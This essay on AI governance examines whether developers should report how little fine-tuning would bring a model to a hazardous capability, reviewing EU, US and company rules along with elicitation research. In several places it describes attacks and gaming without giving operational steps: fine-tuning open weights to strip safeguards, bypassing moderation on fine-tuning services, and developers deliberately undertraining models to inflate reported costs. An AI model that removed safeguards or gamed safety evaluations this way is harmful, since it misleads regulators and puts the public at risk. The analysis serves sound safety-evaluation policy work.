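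A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For example, a provider that had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data might offer evidence that the model was slow to learn it. The Commission would then have to judge that evidence without a standard test.

### The missing official method

The Commission has the power to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, but it doesn't seem to have made this a priority. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reported on an internal document that listed the designation criteria among the rules the Commission had "de-prioritized". LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether this meant the Commission wouldn't adopt them that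 year.

The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in a designation. The criterion that includes these two factors also includes adaptability, but the Commission doesn't mention adaptability in that answer.

The Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), has published six outside studies to help put these rules into practice. They cover subjects such as training compute, safety benchmarks and the number of people a model reaches, but none of the titles concerns adaptability or the resources a model needs to learn.

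In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose identifying the most capable models by combining each model's scores on tests of subjects such as science, mathematics and programming. They weight the scores using *principal components analysis*, a statistical technique that finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most. A model counts as highly capable if its combined score passes a threshold based on a reference model that the regulator would choose. The score measures current performance and does not account for how quickly a model could learn.

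Another of the studies, *A framework for general-purpose AI model categorisation*, does include learning. It proposes assessing models in four areas, one of which is "Conceptualisation, Learning and Abstraction". But the assessment is meant to determine whether a model is general-purpose, not whether it presents systemic risk.

The Commission does use the amount of further training to decide who is legally responsible for a modified model. Its July 2025 guidelines suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Dangerous changes can take far less. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, the strictly filtered model caught up in biology after fine-tuning on about 5% as many tokens as its training set contained. That model was tiny, but there is no reason to expect that learning a hazardous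 task would take anywhere near a third of the compute needed to build a model.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, has been able to enforce the rules by requesting documents, running evaluations, demanding corrections and issuing fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Its evaluations could presumably include fine-tuning a model.

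The AI Office is still working out how outsiders should test models. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on *embedded evaluations*, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. It suggests discussing access to training data and advance notice of new training methods, among other kinds of access. Both would help evaluators measure how quickly a model learns, but none of the workshop's listed questions is about that.

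### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models present systemic risk.

The chapter's list of 14 model capabilities that could be sources of systemic risk includes "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks", along with offensive hacking, deception and long-term planning. Companies that sign the Code must consider these sources when they identify a model's risks. But the Code doesn't define adaptive learning or set a test for it. It is also unclear whether the phrase covers a model that someone else fine-tunes or only one that learns from its own experience.

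Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Learning isn't one of them, so a company could consider fast learning when it draws up its list of risks and never measure it.

The section on testing has more practical effect. The Code defines *model elicitation* as "technical work to systematically enhance a model's capabilities", which could include teaching a skill as well as bringing one out. Signatories must use state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. The Code's examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, more computing during the test, and tools.

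The Code requires testers, at a minimum, to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. If a company's risk scenario involves a professional team that downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, the company should test the model after comparable fine-tuning. OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss is an example. If the scenario involves an ordinary user with a chat window, good prompting may be enough. The Code therefore requires a company to measure what some models can do after further training and what others can do now, depending on whom it expects to misuse them.

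The Code does not specify how much of this training to do, although it does describe the outside attackers who might try to steal a model's weights as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, working for several months with up to €1 million. Testers would know how much fine-tuning to do if the Code similarly described the people who might train a stolen or downloaded model. Without that description, two companies could do very different amounts of fine-tuning and both claim to have matched a realistic attacker.

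Signatories must give testers enough computing power and suitable access, which can include the internal signals used in training. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories must then report to the AI Office their results and how they elicited the model's capabilities. A report could meet these requirements with a single score after fine-tuning, without showing how little training would have produced the same score.

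Developers can also raise a model's score without fine-tuning it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' reported practices with the Code's requirements. According to one entry, a developer varied the computing power available in cybersecurity tests and gave the model five attempts in some weapons-related tests. These methods reveal more of what a model can do now, but they don't show what it could learn.

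### Safety margins and comparisons with earlier models

The Code also requires companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for capability improvements after the assessment, for tests that underestimated the model, and for safeguards that people get around. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin.

A margin measured in test scores may be a poor guide to how close a model is to being dangerous. Models A and B in the first section's invented table both started 48 points below the threshold, but A needed far fewer examples to cross it. If a company set the same margin for both, the margin would cover much less further training for A than for B.

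The Code requires companies to define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, but they can add "other suitable metrics". A company could therefore define a risk level partly by the cost of learning, though it doesn't have to. For example, it could treat a model as high-risk if $10,000 of fine-tuning would bring it to a dangerous level of capability.

A similar problem affects the exemptions for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. A company can skip independent external evaluation for a model that qualifies. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the existing one on relevant short tests, apart from negligible differences. The company must also foresee no new kind of risk scenario and know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. If model B were already on the market, model A would meet the test-score condition because both score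 12%. The condition on other differences should exclude A if the company knows how quickly A learns, but the company is not required to find out.

### When the Code requires a new assessment

Under the Code, companies must run quick tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose based on time, training compute or other changes. They must also update their report to the AI Office if something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The Code's examples of such developments include further post-training, new tools, more compute during use, and better evaluation methods. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model's capabilities haven't changed.

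The example of better evaluation methods matters because a new training method can greatly reduce the training a model needs to learn a skill, without any change to the model. If outside researchers showed that a model could learn a skill from 20 examples instead of 10,000, the old assessment would be out of date. The Code would probably require a new one, but only if the company noticed the result and judged it important enough.

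If the company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the full assessment before releasing the change. This rule suits occasional releases better than continual training. A company that updated a model every five hours, as Cursor does with its coding model, couldn't run a 20-day evaluation each time. It would have to rely on quick tests and decide when many small changes had added up to a material one.

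### The word "easily" in Executive Order 14110

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, covered models that could become dangerous through further training as well as those that already were. It applied to *dual-use foundation models*, defined as large, general models that showed high performance at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or "could be easily modified to exhibit" it. Those tasks included helping non-experts to make biological weapons and enabling powerful cyberattacks.

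Under this definition, a model that performed badly today could still count as dangerous. In learning-curve notation, a model was covered if s(n) reached the threshold T at some n within a budget b. The order didn't set a value for b or specify whether to measure it in examples, computing or money.

What counts as "easily" also depends on who modifies the model. Training that would be routine for a company with its own reinforcement learning system might be impossible for a novice. The order didn't specify whether the person already had good training data, which may cost more than the computing. It also didn't distinguish removing a model's refusals from teaching it something new, although removing refusals is usually much cheaper. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using its dangerous capabilities.

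The models trained by Shilov and colleagues show how much room this left for interpretation. Most people would say the model that had unlearned biology was easy to retrain. They could disagree about the strictly filtered model, because retraining it took little time, given its small size, but needed a large supply of biology text.

Companies didn't have to settle the question in practice. Until the Commerce Department set other technical conditions, the order's reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies training these models had to report the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The order's definition referred loosely to how much training a model would need, but the order didn't require developers to measure that amount.

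### US rules since the order

No federal rule now in force appears to contain a similar phrase. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one.

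The California law lets the developer choose the tests. A company could include fine-tuning in its framework, but it could also comply by reporting scores for the finished model, because the law doesn't require it to measure how much training the model would need to learn something new.

An earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to describe how their tests dealt with the risks of modifications after training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to test whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Neither bill set a training budget for the tests or required developers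 to find the smallest amount of training that would create such risks.

### Companies' own frameworks

The leading developers also have policies on when a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, tests under these policies "focus on whether a model has any of the prespecified capabilities". Such tests measure what the model can do now, although the results depend on how much effort the testers make.

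According to the report, developers often compare a new model's scores with those of a model they have already judged safe, and may skip more expensive tests if the new model scores consistently lower. This shortcut has the same weakness as the Code's exemption, because a model with lower scores could still be quicker to train.

The table compares the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as of the end of 2025. *Effective compute* is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods.

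| Policy | Fine-tuning before tests | Allowance for later improvement | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Yes, if OpenAI will release the weights; otherwise a version that rarely refuses | Treats test results as a lower bound on capability | For a new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain, or a change such as opening the model to fine-tuning |
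| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | At least basic fine-tuning to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less | An informal forecast of improvement before the next full test | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of progress in fine-tuning and other methods |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | No specific commitment; tests give the model supporting software and other aids | An alert level below the dangerous level | Regularly, and when a later version has significantly better capabilities |

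None of the three policies specified a budget for fine-tuning. OpenAI's policy called for a score after further training if the company planned to release the weights, and otherwise for a score of current abilities, using a model that rarely refused. Anthropic's policy required some fine-tuning of every model the company fully assessed, but the minimum was training to make the model usable, not to teach it a dangerous skill. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's policy called mainly for a score of current abilities, with a margin.

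OpenAI's rule about opening a model to fine-tuning most clearly reflects that access to training can change the risk even when the model stays the same. A closed model that was safe in a chat window might not be safe once customers could train it. The rule required a new assessment in such cases if the old one no longer applied, but it didn't require OpenAI to measure how much training a customer would need to make the model unsafe.

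Anthropic's six-month rule dealt with a different problem: old test results become less reliable as training methods improve. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no more precise measure of how much these improvements added to a model's abilities. Repeating the same fine-tuning test with each new method would provide such a measure, at least for the skills tested.

### What earlier versions required

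Some earlier versions of these policies were more specific about training. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI planned to test models fine-tuned for each kind of misuse, whether or not it intended to release the weights, and to run new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. By 2025, the policy made fine-tuning depend on how much access outsiders would have. That saves effort on closed models but leaves less evidence about what someone could do with stolen weights.

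Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The version in the table gave no such intervals.

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, came closest to setting a learning cost. It placed a model in a higher danger category if the model could do certain dangerous things immediately or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, better prompts and tools. Because the policy set both a budget and a threshold, testers could in principle answer yes or no. A yes would show that the learning cost was below 1% of the training cost, but not how far below.

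A percentage of training cost is an odd way to set an attacker's budget, however, because people who misuse models don't become richer when training becomes more expensive. For gpt-oss-120b, 1% of the estimated computing cost would be about $42,000, much less than the seven-figure budget of the attacker OpenAI imagined. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, 1% would be $10 million, which few criminals could spend.

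The same policy included a safety buffer that shows how companies first thought about later improvement. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and to design its tests to identify models that still had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the dangerous level. A model that passed would therefore be tested again before it could reach that level. This works for a developer that is steadily scaling up its general training. But a model with one-sixth of the necessary effective compute could still need only a few hundred well-chosen examples to learn one hazardous task, so the buffer depended on how thoroughly Anthropic fine-tuned the model in each test.

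The 1% rule was gone by the 2025 version, which referred instead to the resources of a realistic attacker. Anthropic then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, so the 2025 provisions in the table are also out of date.

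## Whether the cost of learning should be reported as a risk measure

No law or company policy now in force appears to require a developer to find out how little training would make its model dangerous. Some researchers have proposed tests that come close to measuring this.

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure how much an attacker could improve a hacking system with a fixed amount of computing. Most audits test the system roughly as the developer supplies it, but an attacker could allow it more attempts or more steps, or have it improve its own prompt, workflow or weights. With eight processor-hours on Nvidia's H100, which cost $16 at $2 an hour, changes like these raised a model's success rate on a set of high-school hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting level.

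Only one of the five kinds of change adjusts the weights, so the proposal isn't purely a test of learning. It also fixes the budget and measures the score, so it doesn't show whether four hours would have been enough. Wei and colleagues gave their imagined attacker no outside information and no help from a stronger model, because otherwise it would be unclear whether the model or the helper had caused the risk. This restriction makes the result easier to interpret but leaves out an attacker who buys good training data.

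OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presents its tests of gpt-oss in the hope of guiding other groups that plan to release weights. Developers who followed its example would report a model's score after training with one large budget, but not the smallest budget needed to reach a threshold.

### The case for reporting it

A capability score describes a model as the developer released it, but attackers can then change the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It adds that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protections can only make harmful fine-tuning costly. If this is right, a developer who says its open-weight model is protected is claiming only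 that harmful fine-tuning would be costly, and readers need to know how costly.

The figure would also help with closed models. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let customers fine-tune model A or model B, the two invented models from the first section. Both score 12%, but A crosses the threshold after 100 examples, so the company should be much more reluctant to allow fine-tuning of A. It also has more reason to guard A's weights against theft.

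For a deployed system that keeps learning from its users, the number of examples it needs to cross a threshold suggests how often to test it. If it needs about 100 useful examples and its users produce that many in a day, a monthly test could come weeks too late.

A fall in the cost of learning might also give early warning. Suppose a developer's last three models all scored 12% on a hazardous task, but the first needed 10,000 examples to reach the threshold, the second 1,500 and the third 200. The drop in examples needed would suggest that the next model might manage with a few in its prompt, even though the capability scores had not changed.

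### Predicting a skill before models have it

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied whether real models behave like this, using harmless tasks. On some tasks, models do no better than chance until they reach a certain size or amount of training, and then start to improve. Researchers call this *emergence*. A developer whose models all score at chance has no trend to extrapolate, so it can't tell from the scores when the improvement will start.

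Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning makes the improvement start in weaker models, and that more fine-tuning data makes it start in weaker models still. They measured a model's general strength by its pre-training loss, L, which is its average loss when predicting ordinary text. Stronger models have a lower L. They then described the score on a task as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where B is roughly the score from guessing, E is the loss at which improvement starts, and A is how fast the score rises after that. With D examples of fine-tuning data, they found that

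E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. To predict when a model will have the skill without fine-tuning, they reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

Solving the second formula for D gives a learning cost, the number of examples a model needs to do better than chance. With invented values of k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.7, and natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 2.05 would need about 1,100 examples, one with a loss of 1.95 about 150, and one with a loss of 1.85 about 20. With five examples in the prompt, the skill should appear at a loss of about 1.78. Under this formula, the number of examples needed falls steadily as the loss falls, even while the ordinary scores stay at chance.

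For the main experiment, Snell and colleagues took copies of the three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model from different stages of its pre-training. They fine-tuned the copies on different amounts of data, fitted the formulas, and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) of the true value. When they used all the data from the small model, their predictions succeeded on all four tasks. They then left out the strongest copies to see how early they could have made the prediction.

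| Task | What it tests | Training compute of the first model with the skill, compared with the strongest model needed to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

Predictions from weaker copies than these failed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one prediction between two successful ones also narrowly failed. If a developer used four times as much compute for each new model, the method would give warning roughly one model in advance at best, and less than that for CommonsenseQA.

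The standard for success was also fairly loose. In a separate experiment, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on APPS, a difficult programming test. Without fine-tuning, even the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. The researchers predicted that the skill would appear at a loss about 0.15 nats lower than that model's, which they estimated would take about 325 billion parameters (likely range 250 to 500 billion). A gap of 0.15 nats can therefore separate models that differ more than fourfold in size. Nobody could check the prediction, because Meta hadn't trained a larger Llama 2.

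Snell and colleagues compared several versions of their formula on the same four tasks they used to test it, so the formula may do worse on new tasks. They also predicted when models start to beat chance, which may be long before the models are good enough to be dangerous. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says it is still unclear whether fine-tuning uncovers a skill or speeds up its development. Snell and colleagues raise the same question, and warn that fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those an AI agent performs.

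### Later forecasts that use hints

OpenAI had previously predicted a model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but on tasks where the smaller models already scored above chance. Snell and colleagues thought that high-stakes decisions might require predictions across the same gap in compute for skills that the smaller models don't yet show. Two years later, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) achieved this on one task.

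Their method gives weak models help instead of training. One version puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, and another supplies the whole solution with some of the words hidden. A third lets a stronger model influence each word of the answer. With enough help, even a model that normally scores close to zero gets some answers right, and its score rises smoothly with the amount of help. Leaving aside upper and lower limits on the score, van Adrichem and colleagues fit

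score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and the three βs are fitted numbers. Setting H to zero predicts the score without help. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 6, revealing half the solution (H = 0.5) would be worth as much as multiplying the compute by 10^1.5, or about 32.

In one series of models, the formula for the version with a stronger model was fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations. It predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 operations, 25.9%, to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary forecast from the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several series of models and three tests, the versions that only changed the prompt had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary forecasts.

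With the stronger model, these forecasts were off by an average of 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several training runs at most sizes, but by 10.2 points when they used a single run at each size. Few developers would repeat the pre-training of their larger models to get a better forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues say they haven't tried the method on safety tests.

Their results weaken the argument that developers should measure learning costs to get early warning, because hints may give earlier warning without training a model on a hazardous task. However, testers would still need correct worked solutions to hazardous problems, as they would for fine-tuning. The other arguments for measuring learning costs are unaffected, because a forecast of an untrained model's score doesn't show how much training today's model would need.

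### Whether a thorough capability test is enough

A developer that already fine-tunes its model before testing it doesn't need to report the learning cost as well if the model stays far below the threshold after the largest realistic budget. The developer could say only that the cost exceeds that budget, which the score already implies.

If the fine-tuned model crosses the threshold, the developer also needs to know how much the fine-tuning costs. A cost of $100 calls for different precautions than $1 million because far more people can spend $100. A developer could therefore start with one large budget and test smaller ones only if the model crosses the threshold.

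Testing at several budgets can be expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt by a leading model at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks costs about $3,000 to $5,000. Six budgets with five training runs each would produce 30 versions of a model, and testing each version once would cost $90,000 to $150,000. Starting with a middle budget and moving up or down after each result would take fewer tests.

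### Whether the figure depends too much on the tester

Two groups could train the same model with different methods and data and get very different learning costs. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that even the choice of safety test and grader could change the conclusion about how fine-tuning had affected a model's safety. Some fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers to the safety questions, and automated graders judged those answers unreliably.

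Capability scores have the same weakness, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses show, but people still find them useful when they know the test conditions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing a specific capability for the fine-tuning to produce, so that testers have a reason for their settings and can compare results. For learning costs, evaluators could use one standard method to compare models fairly, and also report the lowest cost they found by any method, since that is a better estimate of what a competent attacker would need.

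A developer that wants to release a model would also have a reason to train it badly, since choosing a poor learning rate or stopping early would raise the reported cost of learning. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem by trying to beat the developer's figure. If the developer reports 1,000 examples and the evaluators reach the threshold with 50, the lower result replaces the higher one.

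Any measured cost is only an upper bound, so someone might also find a cheaper method after the report is published. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* makes a similar point about capability tests. A group of testers can stand in for a particular set of attackers, but probably not for the entire machine-learning research community, which might later find ways to make a released model much more dangerous. The paper suggests forecasting such improvements and repeating the tests as methods advance.

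Repeating the tests works well while a model stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can restrict the model if the cost of learning falls. The developer can't restrict it after releasing the weights, so the case for a large safety margin is stronger for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend that developers of open-weight models set more cautious limits before release.

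### Whether the figure would separate leading models

All the leading models might learn a hazardous task from a few examples. Reporting how many examples each one needed would then do little to distinguish them.

There is some evidence that models with equally poor scores can differ in how good they become after training. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict how good ten *base models*, which had undergone pre-training but little or no post-training, would become at programming. Base models almost always fail complete programming tasks because they can't use the tools reliably. Yu and colleagues therefore replayed successful solutions by stronger models, found the first step after which the program passed its tests, and tested each base model at that point.

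They measured the probability each base model gave to the successful step, whether it could pick that step out from failed alternatives, and whether it could write a working step itself. They then ranked the models by each measure and compared the rankings with how the finished models ranked on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The rank correlations were 0.964, 0.903 and 0.988, where 1 is perfect agreement. For HumanEval, a common test of writing short functions, the correlation was −0.394, so models that did better on it tended to do worse on SWE-bench Verified once finished.

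These tests predict how well a model performs after its developer's full post-training. They don't measure the cost of learning, because how little training a model needs to reach a threshold could differ from how well it eventually performs. The ten models also varied widely in size, and a few leading models of similar strength would be harder to rank. But the results suggest that a cheap test can reveal differences in the effect of training that don't show up in failing scores.

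Evaluators could also try smaller budgets, like the one that separated A from B. If every leading model crossed the threshold after 20 examples, the figure wouldn't help anyone choose between them, but regulators would know that low capability scores offered little reassurance about any of them.

### When training isn't the main obstacle

For many hazardous tasks, an attacker may lack something other than a trained model. Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced groups. Training data may cost more than computing, as O'Brien and colleagues estimated for their biology models. In biology, an attacker must also be able to do laboratory work.

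Listing the required examples, computing and specialist help separately would answer part of this objection, because readers could see which of them was scarce. The barrier can also change over time. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the level that OpenAI calls High. Small models need much less hardware, so computing would then be less of a barrier.

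Laboratory skill is harder to include. Suppose a model needs only 50 examples to reach the threshold on written biology questions, but novices who use it still can't complete the experiment. A learning cost of 50 examples would then exaggerate the danger. A better threshold would be the point at which the model helps people complete the work, but measuring that would require a laboratory trial at every training budget. Learning costs are therefore easier to use for hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack on a test system worked.

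A high learning cost can also make a model seem safer than it is. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data were slow to learn biology, but they answered simple questions well when the relevant text was in the prompt. Testers would have to report what a model can do with documents and tools as well as what it can learn through training.

### A report on models A and B

Suppose evaluators must report on models A and B before their developer decides whether to release the weights. They also test model C, whose weights anyone can already download. All the figures in this table are invented, and those for A and B extend the first section's example.

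| | Model A | Model B | Model C, already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no training | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Score after 10 examples | 31% | 12% | 12% |
| Score after 100 examples | 62% | 14% | 15% |
| Score after 1,000 examples | 67% | 36% | 44% |
| Score after 3,000 examples | 69% | 51% | 61% |
| Score after 10,000 examples | 70% | 63% | 66% |
| Smallest tested budget that reached 60% | 100 examples | 10,000 examples | 3,000 examples |
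| Training runs that reached 60% at that budget | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Computing for one such run | $2 | $200 | $60 |
| Examples for one such run, at $50 each | $5,000 | $500,000 | $150,000 |

Beside the table, the evaluators would describe the test and the threshold, and explain why they think that threshold matters for risk. In this example, the model must correctly answer at least 60% of 200 questions it was not trained on. The evaluators would state that they fine-tuned all the weights on worked answers, tried six learning rates at each budget, and averaged five runs with different examples. They would also list the other methods they tried, including those that failed, and give the date.

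Evaluators should also report where the examples came from. Here, specialists wrote them because nothing suitable was public. If someone later published a similar set, the $5,000 cost for A would fall to almost nothing, and the $500,000 cost for B would fall too. As a check, the evaluators could train A on 100 examples with the answers shuffled, which should leave its score near 12%.

An attacker who can download C already needs only about $150,000 of examples, so releasing B wouldn't make the task cheaper with this method. Releasing A would cut the cost to $5,000, though neither release would appear to add anything if judged by capability scores alone.

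With 200 questions, the margin of error on a score of 62% is about 7 points in either direction, so A's true score after 100 examples could be below the 60% threshold. A's score exceeds the threshold by more than the margin of error only after 1,000 examples. B's score of 63% after 10,000 examples isn't clearly above it either. The evaluators could use more questions, or report that A probably needs no more than 100 examples to reach the threshold, and almost certainly no more than 1,000.

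The costs also leave out the search for a good method. The evaluators made 30 training runs at each budget, whereas an attacker who knew the best learning rate would need only one. An attacker who didn't know it could spend $12 to try all six learning rates for A, but might have trouble judging which version worked best without a reliable test.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Companies could more easily adopt a related proposal. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers test two versions of each model, one that refuses nothing and the one that the public uses. Testing the first shows what the model could do if someone got past its safeguards, and testing the second shows how well the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues draw different conclusions from the four possible combinations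 of results.

| | The public version reliably refuses | The public version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Probably safe to offer as a service or to release the weights | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model |
| Dangerous capability found | May be safe as a restricted service, but not with open weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

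They illustrated this with models from 2024 and questions about chemistry. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. GPT-4o and o1 scored 70% to 75% on the chemistry test, Claude about 55% and Gemini about 45%. If a score above 60% were unacceptable, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release, while o1 might be safe as a service. They suggested that Claude and Gemini might be safe even with open weights. They stressed that this was an illustration and not a safety assessment.

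The suggestion about open weights shows that the proposal leaves out the effect of fine-tuning. Claude was about five points below the assumed threshold, and the test didn't measure how much fine-tuning would close that gap. If 100 examples were enough, the weights wouldn't be safe to release under the same 60% rule. Similarly, if A and B never refuse, each scores 12% in both versions, so their results are identical.

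Bowen and colleagues defend using both tests, even though one might seem enough to argue that a model is safe, either because it lacks a capability or because it refuses to use it. They say the second test helps people prepare for later models and for failures of the safeguards. Reporting the cost of learning could serve the same purpose. If a model is harmless today but learns a hazardous task from a few examples, that is a reason to improve security before its successor arrives.

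The two proposals also overlap. Bowen and colleagues want developers to test whether attackers can get around the safeguards, including through fine-tuning services. Researchers have shown that attackers can bypass the moderation on these services. Testers could report the result as a learning cost, such as the number of examples needed to raise the model's compliance with dangerous requests from 10% to 90%. They would then have one cost for removing the safeguards and another for adding the missing skill.

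### The risks of measuring and publishing the cost

Measuring the learning cost of a hazardous task requires training a model to do it. If the training succeeds, it produces a dangerous model that a thief or an employee could copy. Bowen and colleagues face a milder version of this problem, because their proposal requires a version of the model that never refuses. They think strict security and limited access can control the risk.

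Security would have to be stricter for models that have also learned a new skill. Evaluators could delete each trained version after testing it, stop training once the model crosses the threshold, and use harmless substitute tasks where possible. Shilov and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, compared defences using such tasks. But a substitute task can have a different learning cost from the real one, so a developer that avoids all hazardous training has to accept a less certain estimate.

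Publishing the results creates another risk. A criminal could use the table for A, B and C to choose a model, work out how many examples to buy, and see that the plan is likely to work. The training method and the examples would be even more useful. Measuring a learning cost involves both assessing dangerous capabilities and drawing them out of a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls some research on assessing them an "area of mutual interest", but warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities could be too sensitive to share.

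Bowen and colleagues suggest giving the public less detail than the government. At a minimum, companies would say publicly whether a model had crossed particular capability thresholds. They would give the full methods and results in confidence to trusted government bodies, such as AI safety institutes, which would publish summaries. Government testers would also get access to the version of the model without safeguards to check the companies' claims.

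The public summary of learning costs might include only the result that A reached the threshold within a small budget and B did not. The regulator or an outside evaluator would also see the full curve, the training method and a description of the data. The individual examples could stay with the developer, where evaluators could inspect them.

Secrecy makes a weak test harder to notice. When OpenAI kept its biology thresholds private, even METR couldn't judge how far gpt-oss was from them. A confidential report on the cost of learning would therefore need a reader who has the expertise and computing power to repeat some of the training, and who is allowed to say publicly if the developer's figure was too high.

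Even a brief public summary containing the words "within a small budget" could help an attacker by revealing A's weakness if the developer has released the weights. It would do less harm if the developer keeps A on its own servers, though it might make the weights a more attractive target for theft. A regulator that received the figure before the release could still ask the developer to withhold the weights.
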